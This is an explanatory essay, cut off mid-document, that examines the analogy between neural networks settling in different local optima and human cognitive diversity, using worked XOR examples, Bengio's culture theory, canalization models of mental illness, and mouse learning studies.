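# Do minds settle in different local optima? The neural-network analogy for cognitive diversity and the evidence on convergent representations

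## What does it mean to say that two learners settled in different local optima?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable connections. It learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers give the connections random strengths, then run a procedure that uses the examples to adjust the strengths little by little until the outputs are good enough. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same examples, can finish with very different strengths because they started with different random ones, and both can do the task equally well.

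Writers on the mind have used neural networks as a model of human differences. In this analogy, people are learners who started in slightly different places, improved by small steps, and ended with different ways of thinking, some of them good and some of them hard to leave. Writers usually say that such learners "settled in different local optima", a phrase from the mathematics of optimisation, where it has a narrow meaning. Used loosely, it can mean that two learners have different wiring, represent the world differently, or act differently, and none of these follows automatically from the others.

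### Weights, loss and descent

Each unit in a network multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, adds the results, subtracts a threshold, and passes the total through a squashing function, which turns large positive totals into something near 1 and large negative totals into something near 0. Learning adjusts only the weights and thresholds, so thresholds count as weights too. Units between the input and the output are called *hidden units*.

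The example throughout is exclusive-or, a small task with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. The right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1 (01 and 10) and 0 otherwise (00 and 11). A network without hidden units cannot do this. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) explained that the difficulty arises because the inputs with least in common must receive the same answer. Two hidden units are enough, and the network then has nine weights: two connections and a threshold for each hidden unit and for the output unit.

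The *loss* is the number that training tries to lower, and it measures how wrong the outputs are. For exclusive-or one can run all four inputs, take the gap between each output and the right answer, square the gaps and add them up. A perfect network has a loss of 0. A network that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 1. Every setting of the nine weights has some loss, so one can picture the loss as a height above a nine-dimensional space of settings. This is the *loss landscape*, and training is a walk downhill in it. Bengio (2012), in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, a paper that applies the picture to brains, writes each step of the walk as

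θ ← θ − αg

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and α is a small constant called the learning rate. The gradient, g, lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. If the loss rises at a rate of 0.4 per unit of some weight, and α is 0.25, the rule lowers that weight by 0.1. The procedure changes all the weights at once, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, often thousands of times. This is called *gradient descent*, or *stochastic* gradient descent when g is estimated from one example or a small batch. The rule uses only the slope at the current weights, so a lower minimum some distance away has no effect on it.

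A network starts training from random weights, called its *initialisation*. The randomness is necessary because, as Rumelhart and colleagues pointed out, if all the weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections at every step and remain copies of one another. Small random weights prevent this. A number called the *seed* fixes these weights and any other random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. "Two seeds" is shorthand for two runs that differ only in their seed.

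A *local optimum*, or local minimum, is a weight setting that no small change improves. It is also a *global* optimum if no other setting is better, but a much better one may exist far away. The slope is also zero at a *saddle point*, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the standard example of the surface x² − y², which has a saddle point at the origin. In landscapes with many dimensions, saddle points are more likely than local minima because a minimum has to curve upwards in every direction.

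In practice it is hard to tell what kind of point a training run has reached, because the engineer stops when progress becomes too slow to notice. Bengio therefore speaks of "effective local minima", points where the learner appears stuck given its training method, whatever the true shape of the loss surface. The neutral term for a run's final weights is a *solution*.

### Two networks for one task

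Bland (1998), in *Learning XOR*, mapped the landscape of the nine-weight network and listed representative solutions. Two of them are enough to pull the different claims apart. Writing s for the squashing function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and h₁ and h₂ for the two hidden units, they are:

- Network A: h₁ = s(13x + 13y − 6), h₂ = s(9x + 9y − 13), output = s(14h₁ − 15h₂ − 6)
- Network B: h₁ = s(11x − 12y − 7), h₂ = s(−12x + 11y − 7), output = s(14h₁ + 14h₂ − 6)

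In network A, the first hidden unit computes OR (at least one input is 1), the second computes AND (both inputs are 1), and the output unit computes "OR but not AND". In network B, one hidden unit computes "x but not y", the other computes "y but not x", and the output is 1 if either hidden unit is on.

| Input | Right answer | A: hidden state (OR, AND) | A: output | B: hidden state (x not y, y not x) | B: output |
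|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.003 | 0, 0 | 0.003 |
| 01 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 0, 1 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.000 | 1, 0 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.001 | 0, 0 | 0.002 |

The hidden states in the table are rounded by at most 0.02. The losses are about 0.000008 for A and 0.000013 for B, so both networks are perfect for practical purposes.

They also lie in separate parts of the landscape. Bland tested many millions of weight settings and found that the solutions fall into sixteen basins. Bland could get from any solution to any other in the same basin by passing only through solutions, but could never reach another basin this way. The basins have flat floors, so two runs that end in the same basin can still have different weights.

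Apart from relabelling, Bland's sixteen basins contain only two ways for this network to compute exclusive-or, A and B. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, gives an equivalent network at a different point in the landscape. So does replacing a hidden unit by its opposite (OR by "neither", for example), reversing its connection to the output, and adjusting the output threshold to match. With two orders and four choices of opposites, each solution has eight versions, so eight of the basins are versions of A and eight are versions of B.

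### Different weights, different representations, different behaviour

The claim that two learners have *different weights* is the weakest of the three, and nearly always true. Reordering the hidden units of network A changes eight of its nine numbers but leaves its output the same for every input. This is called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of d hidden units has d! orderings, which is more than three million when d is ten. Differences of this kind are easily mistaken for deeper ones. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two trained networks, each about 99 per cent accurate at telling whether a point lies within an ellipse, and reports that the boundary lines of hidden units with the same index do not match. Reordering alone would produce that mismatch. Finding out whether the two networks divide the plane differently requires comparing the full sets of lines,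 rather than pairing lines by index.

A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity that a system produces for each input. In the example, this pattern is the states of the two hidden units. The natural way to compare representations without being misled by the order of the units is to measure how far apart each system places every pair of inputs. This set of distances is the *representational geometry*. Network A gives 01 and 10 the same hidden state, so the distance between them is 0, and it places 00 and 11 about 1.4 apart. Network B gives 00 and 11 the same hidden state and places 01 and 10 about 1.4 apart. The other four distances are about 1 in both networks. No reordering of the units can turn one geometry into the other, so A and B have different representations as well as different weights.

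*Behaviour* is the output a system gives for each input. Networks A and B behave alike on the task's four inputs, but they differ when x and y are both 0.5, an input outside the task. A outputs almost exactly 1 and B almost exactly 0. A's weights make both of its hidden units depend only on the sum x + y, which is the same for 0.5 + 0.5 as for 0 + 1. B's hidden units depend on which input is larger, and here the two are equal. In effect, A has learned "the total is one" and B has learned "the two differ", and both rules fit the four training examples. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the task and data allow several equally good solutions. Whether two learners "behave the same" therefore depends on which inputs one tries.

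Two learners can represent the same items differently and still behave identically. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the best solutions of a simple class of network with two layers of weights and no squashing function. In such a network, one can stretch or rotate the hidden states and undo the change in the next layer without changing any output. This let them choose weights for which the hidden states of the training items, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant, though the task was to place items in a hierarchy. A squashing function reduces this freedom but does not remove it. For example, a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero changes the representation but can never change the output. These are constructed examples, and whether ordinary training ends anywhere near such odd solutions is a separate question.

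*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose internals nobody designed. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so its whole behaviour can be drawn as a single picture, as can what each hidden unit does. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from gradient descent, and both produce the same image of a skull. The evolved network's hidden units correspond fairly cleanly to parts of the image, while in the trained network the same regularities are broken up and tangled together. The comparison is evidence that networks with the same behaviour can have different representations. It is not evidence that two runs of the same procedure with different random seeds would differ in this way, because the two networks came from different procedures.

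Two networks can also have the same representations and behave differently. If we cut the connection from network A's AND unit to the output, the hidden layer is unchanged, but the network now computes OR instead of exclusive-or. This is compatible with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), which derives that similar representations guarantee similar function. The paper is concerned with the information a representation preserves for a task, whereas behaviour here means the outputs a system actually gives. The altered network's hidden layer still has all the information that exclusive-or requires, but the network no longer uses it.

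### Stuck somewhere worse, or settled somewhere else

Neither A nor B is stuck in a worrying way, but a network can get stuck badly elsewhere in the landscape. Rumelhart and colleagues trained small networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and in two runs the network stopped improving while still wrong. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, one of these networks gave correct outputs for 00 and 10 but 0.5 for both 01 and 11. Whenever its second input was on, both hidden units came on regardless of the first input, so 01 and 11 produced the same hidden state and therefore the same output. The correct output is 1 for 01 and 0 for 11, and a shared output of 0.5 minimizes the squared error. The network's loss was about 0.5, tens of thousands of times that of A or B.

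A learning rate of 0.5 or more, instead of 0.25, was enough to free the stuck network. Bland later examined a network with the same fault, which gave the right output for two inputs and one-half for the other two. Its loss was still above 0.5 after another hundred thousand rounds of training, yet a path led from it to a proper solution, downhill all the way. He also started training from 2,744 points spread systematically over the landscape. Training stopped short of a solution in 85 per cent of cases, but he found a downhill path to a solution from every stopping point. The 85 per cent figure does not indicate how often ordinary training fails, because ordinary training starts from small random weights. Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers, in *The local minima of the error surface of the 2-2-1 XOR network*, proved that this network does have regions of local minima, but that from every finite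 setting of the weights a path that never climbs leads to zero error. The two findings are compatible because the regions are flat, so a path can cross them to an edge without climbing.

The number of local minima depends on more than the task. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the loss and found that the number of minima grew rapidly with the number of hidden units and fell as the penalty increased. Whether a learner is stuck depends on both its learning method and the loss landscape, so changing either may free it.

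The phrase "a different local optimum" covers two different situations. A learner can be stuck at a worse solution than it could reach, like the network at 0.5, or two learners can reach different solutions that work equally well, like networks A and B. In people, the first would be someone caught in a bad pattern, and the second would be two people who think differently but equally well. Evidence that one of these happens is not evidence that the other does.

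### The analogy, part by part

Set out in full, the comparison between training and minds pairs the following things.

| Training a network | In the exclusive-or example | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nine numbers | Strengths of synapses, the connections between neurons |
| Loss | Squared errors summed over four inputs | Whatever a brain optimises |
| Gradient descent | Repeated small changes to the nine numbers | Gradual change in synapses |
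| Initialisation, fixed by the seed | Small random starting weights | Innate or chance differences |
| Training data | Four inputs with their answers | Experience |
| Representation | States of the two hidden units | Patterns of neural activity |
| Behaviour | The output | Judgements and actions |
| Solution | A, B, or the network at 0.5 | A settled way of thinking |

Bengio, who used the comparison to argue that culture helps people escape poor optima, states two of these pairings as hypotheses. The first is that a learning brain approximately optimises some internal objective. He suggests a mixture of future reward and success at predicting sensory input, with weights that evolution may have set. The second is that the brain does this by local descent. His main argument for this is that synapses change only gradually. The human landscape would have about 100 trillion dimensions, one for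 each synapse, compared with nine for the exclusive-or network.

The row for the seed matters most in discussions of cognitive diversity. An experiment that trains two networks from different random seeds keeps the design, the loss and the data the same, so any difference between the trained networks is due to chance alone.

### The landscape of weights and the landscape of states

People also talk of being stuck for much shorter periods, on a crossword clue or on one reading of an ambiguous sentence. This happens in a different landscape, which Bengio warns against confusing with the landscape of weights. His example is the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on the other units. When the weights are held fixed and the network is given an input, the hidden units pass through many patterns of activity, spending more time in those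 that fit the input well. Each pattern corresponds to a state of mind, and the search among patterns is *inference*. One can picture this search as a descent too, but a position in its landscape is a momentary state, and the height is how badly that state fits the input.

On Bengio's account, learning takes minutes, hours or days, whereas inference takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds and can jump from one thought to another without passing through anything in between. Someone who keeps returning to the wrong word for a crossword clue, then finds the right one after a break, has escaped from a poor state, but their synapses may have changed little. A twenty-year habit of hearing every criticism as an attack is a better candidate for a local optimum in the weights, and a single moment of seeing things differently would not show that the person had left it.

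The two landscapes affect each other. The weights determine which states fit a given input, so learning changes the landscape of states. In models like the Boltzmann machine, inference also affects learning, because learning strengthens the patterns of activity that inference settles on. Networks A and B are too simple to show this, since an input fixes their hidden units in a single pass, with no search among states. They can illustrate how two learners come to differ, but not how either might get stuck on a thought.

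## Who has compared minds to networks stuck in local optima, and what for?

Most writers who compare minds to networks in local optima want to explain failures, such as when people stop learning or cannot leave a harmful habit. Bengio used the comparison to explain why people need teachers and a culture. Psychiatrists and neuroscientists have used it to explain mental illness. It has also been used to argue that minds should hardly ever get stuck. Neuroscientists who study mice use it instead to explain why animals that learn a task equally well learn it in different ways.

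### Bengio: why people need other people's ideas

Bengio wanted to explain how people master concepts that hardly anyone could discover alone. In his theory, a brain that improves by small local changes will sooner or later get stuck in an effective local minimum. He then considers which concepts this makes hardest to learn.

Bengio defines a high-level abstraction as a concept that a brain can compute efficiently only through several successive stages of processing. One layer of neurons can detect an edge in an image. Recognising everything that might bring the Riemann integral to mind takes many more layers, because a formula, a graph and a lecture have little in common on the surface. In 2012, networks with many layers were often harder to train than shallow ones, and extra layers sometimes worsened results on new examples. Training went better when engineers first trained each layer separately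 to capture regularities in its input, which helped guide what the middle layers computed. Bengio inferred that a person learning alone is unlikely to reach high-level abstractions by chance.

Genes may supply some abstractions, such as the simple face detection that newborns show, but many are too recent for evolution to have built in. People can't copy synapses from one another either, because the strength of one synapse makes sense only alongside the strengths of many others. But they can talk about something they both see. Suppose an adult and a child are looking at the same animal and the adult names it. If the child's brain tries to predict everything it perceives, including what the adult will say, the word works like the right answer in a training example. It pushes the higher levels of the child's brain towards features that predict the word. This hint changes the loss landscape,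 so the place where the learner had stalled may no longer be a minimum.

Bengio proposes that a population first finds an abstraction by searching in parallel. Its members start from different configurations of synapses, a few happen to start where learning leads to a good solution, and the rest learn from their example. Copying alone would speed up the search only in proportion to the number of people, but combining ideas could speed it up far more. Suppose an idea has three parts, each with a hundred possible versions, only one of which is good. Searching for the whole idea at once takes up to a million trials, while searching for each part separately takes at most three hundred. Bengio concedes that real ideas do not divide so neatly, because the value of one depends on which others a person holds.

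The theory leads Bengio to recommend varied schooling and tolerance of marginal beliefs, so that people explore more of the space of ideas. Lu Hong and Scott Page had already built a formal model in which groups of problem solvers benefit from such diversity. Bengio also admits that the landscape keeps changing if the objective is based on survival, because an animal's prospects depend on what other animals do, and they are learning and evolving too. He thinks the goal of understanding how the world works is much more stable.

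### An experiment with hints

*Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) used artificial networks to test the claim about hints. Each image was a black-and-white square, 64 pixels wide, containing three Tetris-like shapes. Each shape could have any of four orientations and either of two sizes. The task was to determine whether all three were the same shape, which requires recognising the shapes and then comparing them. The comparison resembles exclusive-or in that no single shape determines the answer.

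The network had two parts. The first processed each of the image's 64 blocks and produced eleven numbers per block, and the second turned these numbers into a yes or a no. In the version with hints, the researchers first trained the first part to identify the shape in each block, or to report that the block was empty, and then trained the second part to answer the yes-or-no question. In the version without hints, they trained both parts together using only the yes-or-no answers. Guessing would give an error of 50 per cent on new images.

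| Training images | Error on new images, with hints | Error on new images, without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

After a long search over settings, a larger network without hints got down to 6.7 per cent with 80,000 images. Most of the standard methods the researchers tried, such as decision trees, did no better than guessing.

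The unhinted network in the table made no errors on its *training* images, however many it had, so its training loss was not stuck. It had found a solution that fitted those images but failed on others, a case of underdetermination in which one solution is much worse than another. Bengio's theory covers this, because it defines the loss as expected error on future examples, but the failure differs from that of the exclusive-or network that gave 0.5 for two of its inputs. Unhinted networks also had some ordinary difficulty reducing the loss. When Gülçehre and Bengio gave an unhinted network more than a million freshly generated images, so that memorising old ones could not help, its error was still 27.5 per cent.

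The best evidence for the theory comes from a network that received hints only at the start. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, its error on new images was still 39 per cent. It then trained on the yes-or-no answers alone, and by the eighteenth pass it made no errors on old or new images. The same design did worse from a random start. The brief hint had moved the network to a part of the landscape from which ordinary descent led to a good solution, and Bengio supposes that a teacher does the same for a pupil.

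Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, solved the task without hints, using newer general-purpose training methods and a network with 98.5 per cent fewer weights. They also rebuilt the earlier network and found that it made progress when trained for more than a thousand passes. They then made a harder task, deciding whether all the symbols in an image could be matched in pairs. Standard image networks averaged between 51 and 81 per cent correct, while one expert human scored 99, and the researchers had to design a new type of network to solve it. The barrier was real, but it depended on the network, the training method and the length of training. Whether people face the same barrier depends on how good the brain's learning method is, and experiments on artificial networks cannot settle that.

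### Canalization: a valley that deepens with use

People who have one mental disorder are more likely to have others, and some researchers infer that a single general factor lies behind them all. In *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation of that factor. In their theory, the symptoms of mental illness are ways of thinking or acting that began as a defence against distress and became so entrenched that they dominate a person's life. They call this entrenchment *canalization*, a term the biologist Conrad Waddington introduced in 1942 for the way development keeps to a fixed course. He pictured development as a ball rolling down a slope with valleys of different depths.

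One member of the group, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that all living systems act to reduce *free energy*, a statistical score of surprise or uncertainty. Free energy plays the part of the loss in this theory. A position in the landscape is a state of belief, and both perception and learning move it downhill. The steepness of a valley stands for the *precision* of a belief, meaning the inverse of its variance. The link is easiest to see when a belief is a bell curve around a favoured value m, with variance σ². If the height at x is the negative logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to x, then, apart from a constant,

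height = (x − m)² / 2σ²

The curvature of this valley is the precision, 1/σ². A value one unit away from m lies 0.5 above the valley floor when the variance is 1, and 2 above it when the variance is 0.25. A more confident belief therefore has a valley with steeper walls, and shifting it takes stronger evidence.

Carhart-Harris and colleagues compare canalization to a river that carves its own bed. Neurons that are repeatedly active together strengthen their connections, so each use of a pattern makes the next use easier. Someone who has been hurt may begin to think badly of themselves, and each repetition makes the habit easier to fall into. They may also avoid situations that could have proved them wrong.

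Bengio's learner stalls before reaching a good solution, whereas a canalized person may have reached one that worked and kept it after their circumstances changed. For example, constant alertness to danger suits a soldier in combat but causes trouble in civilian life. The theory's proponents accept that devoted experts and religious people can be strongly canalized without being ill. They say that judging whether someone is ill also requires knowing the person's circumstances and whether the pattern does harm. They describe attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and psychotic disorders as harder cases, because these can involve a loss of inhibition.

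Their proposed remedy comes from *simulated annealing*, a search method that escapes local minima by sometimes moving uphill. It accepts every downhill step, and it accepts a step that climbs by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. The search accepts a climb of 1 about 37 per cent of the time when T is 1, but only about once in 22,000 tries when T is 0.1. The programmer starts with a high temperature so that the search ranges widely, then lowers it so that the search settles. Carhart-Harris and colleagues suggest that psychedelic drugs briefly raise the brain's temperature, which they would measure as greater variety in its spontaneous activity. They also expect the drug to flatten the landscape, which annealing leaves unchanged. They cite randomised trials in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and addiction improved quickly after one or two doses with psychological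 support. These trials are evidence about the treatment, which could work for reasons that have nothing to do with a landscape.

In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik used annealing to explain childhood. She argued that a long, protected childhood lets people search widely through ideas, at high temperature, before they use what they have found as adults. Carhart-Harris and colleagues connect canalization with Gopnik's discussion of "learning traps". A typical trap is to avoid something after one bad experience and so never discover that it is usually harmless. A learner who still explores is more likely to find out. An obvious alternative explanation is that children may consider unlikely ideas because they know less, not because they search differently.

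Later work extends the idea of canalization. *Neural Geometrodynamics, Complexity, and Plasticity* treats the rigidity of mood disorders as a deepening minimum, and distinguishes fast brain activity from slow changes in connections. *Preparing the body for psilocybin therapy* applies the idea to cancer patients who have learned over years of illness to brace and guard their bodies. Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues (2026), in *On the meaning of “plasticity” in neuroscience and mental health research*, warn against treating every change in the brain as a sign of flexibility. Strengthening a connection, for example, can make a habit harder to change, as in chronic pain and drug addiction. On this view, evidence that a treatment makes neurons grow new connections does not show that it helps people escape a minimum.

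### Two landscapes and some doubts

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander explained canalization to a wider audience in *The First Canal Paper*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He uses the ball to represent a person's current train of thought. A fundamentalist who moves from explaining Genesis to explaining Exodus has moved the ball, whereas one who becomes an atheist has acquired a different landscape. Alexander once took a drug that made his thoughts loop, and he could not stop the loop by willpower. It stopped when the drug wore off, which he interprets as a change in the landscape under the ball.

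Arthur Juliani, Adam Safron and Ryota Kanai built this distinction into the theory in *A Deep Learning Approach to Refining the Canalization Theory of Psychopathology* (2024). They give each person one landscape for inference and another for training, much as Bengio separates states of mind from synapses. Either landscape can be canalized too much or too little, and each of the four cases corresponds to a familiar failure of neural networks. Alexander illustrates these failures with a network learning to recognise dogs.

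| | Too canalized | Not canalized enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Overfitting: it recognises only the dogs it has seen | Underfitting: it calls every animal a dog |
| Training | Loss of plasticity: having learned retrievers, it cannot learn chihuahuas | Catastrophic forgetting: learning chihuahuas wipes out retrievers |

Alexander's essay pairs the two training failures the other way round, but a passage it quotes from the paper describes over-canalized training as an inability to learn or change. That passage gives ADHD and autism the same profile, with too little canalization in inference and too much in training. Schizophrenia has the opposite profile, with too much in inference and too little in training.

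One of Alexander's objections to the original theory was that it made every disorder a case of too much canalization. Having four categories answers that objection but raises another, which is that the model seems able to fit opposite diagnoses of the same condition. Other researchers, for example, describe autism as overfitting.

A more basic doubt is what the landscape's dimensions and height represent. Astral Codex Ten's author admits that he cannot say, even after years of following these theories. His best guess is a space of all possible thoughts, with free energy as the height. In the exclusive-or example, both were defined exactly, so anyone could calculate whether a given point was a minimum. Without such definitions, saying that a habit lies in a deep valley adds little to saying that it is hard to break. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Reflections on Canalization and Psychopathology*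 similarly calls canalization a "descriptive metaphor".

Alexander still thinks the approach is probably part of the truth. Genes, brain injuries and contaminants during pregnancy can all cause ADHD, so he reasons that they must affect some common parameter. He argues that researchers would have found it by now if it were a simple physical quantity, such as the level of one hormone, so it is more likely to be computational. This argument by elimination leaves out the possibility that one diagnosis covers several different conditions.

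### The argument that minds should rarely be stuck

The landscape analogy can also support the opposite conclusion. The argument is that local minima are rare in landscapes with many dimensions. Suppose that, at a flat point, each of n directions is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest. The point is a minimum only if all of them curve up, which has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 512 for the nine-weight network and less than 1 in 10³⁰ for a network with a hundred weights. A brain with 100 trillion synapses would almost never reach a local minimum, because almost every flat point would be a saddle point, where at least one direction still leads down.

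Applied to everyday life, the argument implies that if some small step always improves matters, people never have to feel worse to get better. On this view, pain marks a rise in the loss, so a painful thought such as "I am worthless" is a step in the wrong direction and probably false. The argument also implies that a series of small improvements should be enough to overcome addictions and mental illnesses, and that minds have no deep local minima to get stuck in.

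The geometric argument is a rule of thumb, because real curvatures are not independent coin tosses and training does not stop at randomly chosen flat points. Still, its conclusion about networks has some support. Gülçehre and Bengio cite research suggesting that true local minima are not generally why training stalls, although only experiments can show how common bad ones are. But a learner can be stuck without being in a true local minimum, as Bland's exclusive-or network was, and Bengio's theory requires only effective local minima.

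The inference from networks to people is weak. Engineers choose designs and training methods partly because they work well together, so their success is little evidence about learners in general. The geometry also describes weights, whereas "I am worthless" is a passing state of mind, which belongs to the landscape of states.

Treating pain as a measure of loss is harder to justify, and it fails in the cases that matter most. On the canalization account, taking the drug or staying at home brings relief each time, and that relief deepens the valley. Someone who always chose what felt better would be doing what the addict does. A lower loss would guarantee truer beliefs only if the brain optimised accuracy alone, and Bengio supposes that it also optimises reward.

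### Equal skill by different routes

The mouse experiment in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) concerns learners who succeed. The team trained 40 mice to turn a wheel one way when a striped pattern appeared on the left of a screen and the other way when it appeared on the right. The task stayed the same from the first day. Thirty of the mice reached 70 per cent accuracy, after a median of 19 days.

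Some of these mice linked each side to its own response. Others learned about only one side, making one response when the pattern appeared there and the other response whenever it did not. Both strategies work because the pattern is always on one side or the other, and the two kinds of mice reached similar accuracy. Trials with a blank screen, which had no right answer, helped to reveal the difference. Mice that had learned about only one side responded to a blank screen as they did to a pattern on the other side. Networks A and B also responded differently to an input outside the task.

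The differences also appeared in the brain. In the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in learning actions, the chemical signal dopamine responded more strongly to patterns on the learned side, even on days when the mouse was equally accurate on both sides. This shows an internal difference behind equal performance, though dopamine is only one signal and the result doesn't compare whole representations.

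A mouse's early habits predicted its later strategy. Mice that favoured left turns in the first days, before they paid attention to the pattern's position, later learned more about the left side, and mice that favoured right turns learned more about the right. The early bias probably came from a mixture of innate preference and luck in which turns earned a reward, similar to the mixture that a random seed fixes in a network.

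Liebana and colleagues reproduced these histories with a network that had more than one layer of weights, and they explain them with saddle points rather than local minima. The slope near a saddle point is slight, so a learner lingers there and appears to have settled on a strategy. A small early bias can determine which way it leaves. A strategy that lasts for weeks may therefore be a stage on the way to another, so a difference between two learners today does not show that they have reached separate optima.

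### Failure or variety

| Use of the comparison | What it explains | How a learner gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Failure: individuals stall before they reach abstract concepts | Hints from others, and a culture that combines ideas |
| Carhart-Harris and colleagues | Failure: a defence outlives its usefulness | A period of "heating", with support |
| Juliani, Safron and Kanai | Failure: four kinds, from two landscapes | Depends on which landscape is at fault |
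| Gopnik | Failure avoided: children search widely before they settle | Continued exploration |
| Liebana and colleagues | Variety: equally accurate animals use different strategies | No escape needed |

To explain failure by local optima, one must show that the learner could have reached a lower loss. Explaining variety instead requires learners that reach about the same loss with different solutions. Bengio's theory of culture involves both failure and variety, since people who start in different places find solutions that can help others who are stuck. The most direct way to test a claim about variety is to train one network design from many random seeds, measure the loss of every run, and check whether the solutions differ.

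## How many different solutions does training find, and are they really separate?

In the 1980s, researchers who trained a network from many random starts mainly wanted to know how often training fails. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, conceded that gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, but reported that it "very rarely gets stuck in poor local minima". They had seen it get stuck this way only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They reasoned that each added connection gives the landscape another dimension, which provides ways around barriers.

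When Mehta and colleagues added hidden units to networks trained on exclusive-or, they found more minima but not worse ones. With three to six hidden units and a very light penalty on large weights, every minimum they found fitted all four inputs accurately.

### Failures that depend on the start

*Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (Kolen and Pollack, 1990) was less reassuring. Kolen and Pollack trained the nine-weight exclusive-or network from random weights spread evenly between −ρ and ρ, for values of ρ from 0.1 to 10. A run failed if any output was still on the wrong side of 0.5 after 50,000 passes through the four inputs. Few runs failed when ρ was 0.5 or less, the usual choice, but 5 to 50 per cent failed when ρ was between 2 and 4. Kolen and Pollack concluded that Rumelhart and colleagues had been working in the "eye of the storm", where all the starting weights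 are small.

They also fixed seven of the nine starting weights, varied the other two over a grid of 200 by 200 points, and trained a network from each of the 40,000 starts. The starts that led to success and those that led to failure formed intricate patterns, and zooming in revealed more detail, as in a fractal. For the easier task of computing OR, they sorted the final networks by which of their nine weights were positive or negative. In one small region of starting points they counted 37 of the 512 possible sign patterns, and two starts arbitrarily close together could end in different patterns. The 37 patterns are not 37 ways of computing OR, because some of those networks had not finished learning, and swapping the two hidden units can change the pattern without changing what the network computes.

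The failed runs were not necessarily stuck in local minima either, since there was always a path to lower error in Bland's stalled runs of the same network. Kolen and Pollack compared the learner to an object pulled by many bodies at once, which may follow a complicated path before it lands on one of them. They preferred this analogy to that of a climber stuck on a minor peak.

### Saddle points and what they leave out

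The argument that minds should rarely get stuck treated the curvature in each direction as a coin toss, so a flat point in n dimensions had a 2⁻ⁿ chance of being a minimum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gave a more careful version, based on results from statistical physics about random surfaces.

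The curvatures at a flat point are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues spread symmetrically around zero, so half are positive and half negative. The physicists Bray and Dean found that the eigenvalues at the flat points of a random surface have the same spread, but the whole spread shifts with the height of the point. High on the surface it shifts towards negative values, and many directions curve down. Near the bottom it shifts so far towards positive values that every direction curves up. The signs all depend on the loss, so they are not independent. A flat point with a high loss is even less likely to be a minimum than 2⁻ⁿ, the chance if the signs were independent, while one with a loss close to the best possible is quite likely to be a minimum.

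Dauphin and colleagues checked this prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of two standard image collections. They found flat points with Newton's method, which can converge to saddle points as well as minima. Flat points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved down, as on the random surfaces. Many curvatures were close to zero, so plateaus surround the flat points and slow training near them.

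Dauphin and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by Baldi and Hornik that a network with one hidden layer and no squashing function has no poor local minima, only saddle points. The guarantee does not hold for networks with squashing functions. Mehta and colleagues describe earlier work showing that an exclusive-or network with two hidden layers, of two and three units, has poor local minima, contrary to a published claim that such networks had none.

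Every run can also end in a minimum even when minima are a tiny fraction of the flat points. Suppose the loss is the sum of 100 terms, one for each weight, and each term has two valleys separated by a hump, with a loss of 0 at the bottom of one valley and 1 at the bottom of the other. A point is flat if every weight is at the bottom of a valley or the top of a hump, which gives 3¹⁰⁰ flat points. Only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are minima, or about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷. But gradient descent moves each weight into one of its valleys, so it always finishes in a minimum unless a weight starts exactly on top of a hump. If each weight is equally likely to start on either side, about 96 per cent of runs finish with a loss between 40 and 60. The best possible loss is 0, and the chance of reaching it is less than 1 in 10³⁰.

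The final losses alone don't show that 50 was about the best this learner could do. The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* makes a similar point about real networks. It describes a network as many small structures, each of which training finds with some probability, and the loss as the sum of their effects. By the law of large numbers, different runs then finish with similar losses even if none is near the optimum. The post's evidence is research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a trained network that learn well alone from their original starting weights but much worse from new ones. A good solution therefore existed that training from new starting weights would miss. The post makes an exception for the training loss of very oversized networks, which can get close to zero in every run.

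Here too, runs with equal losses can reach different solutions. Two runs that both finish with a loss near 50 will have settled in the same valley for only about half of their weights.

### How many copies does a solution have?

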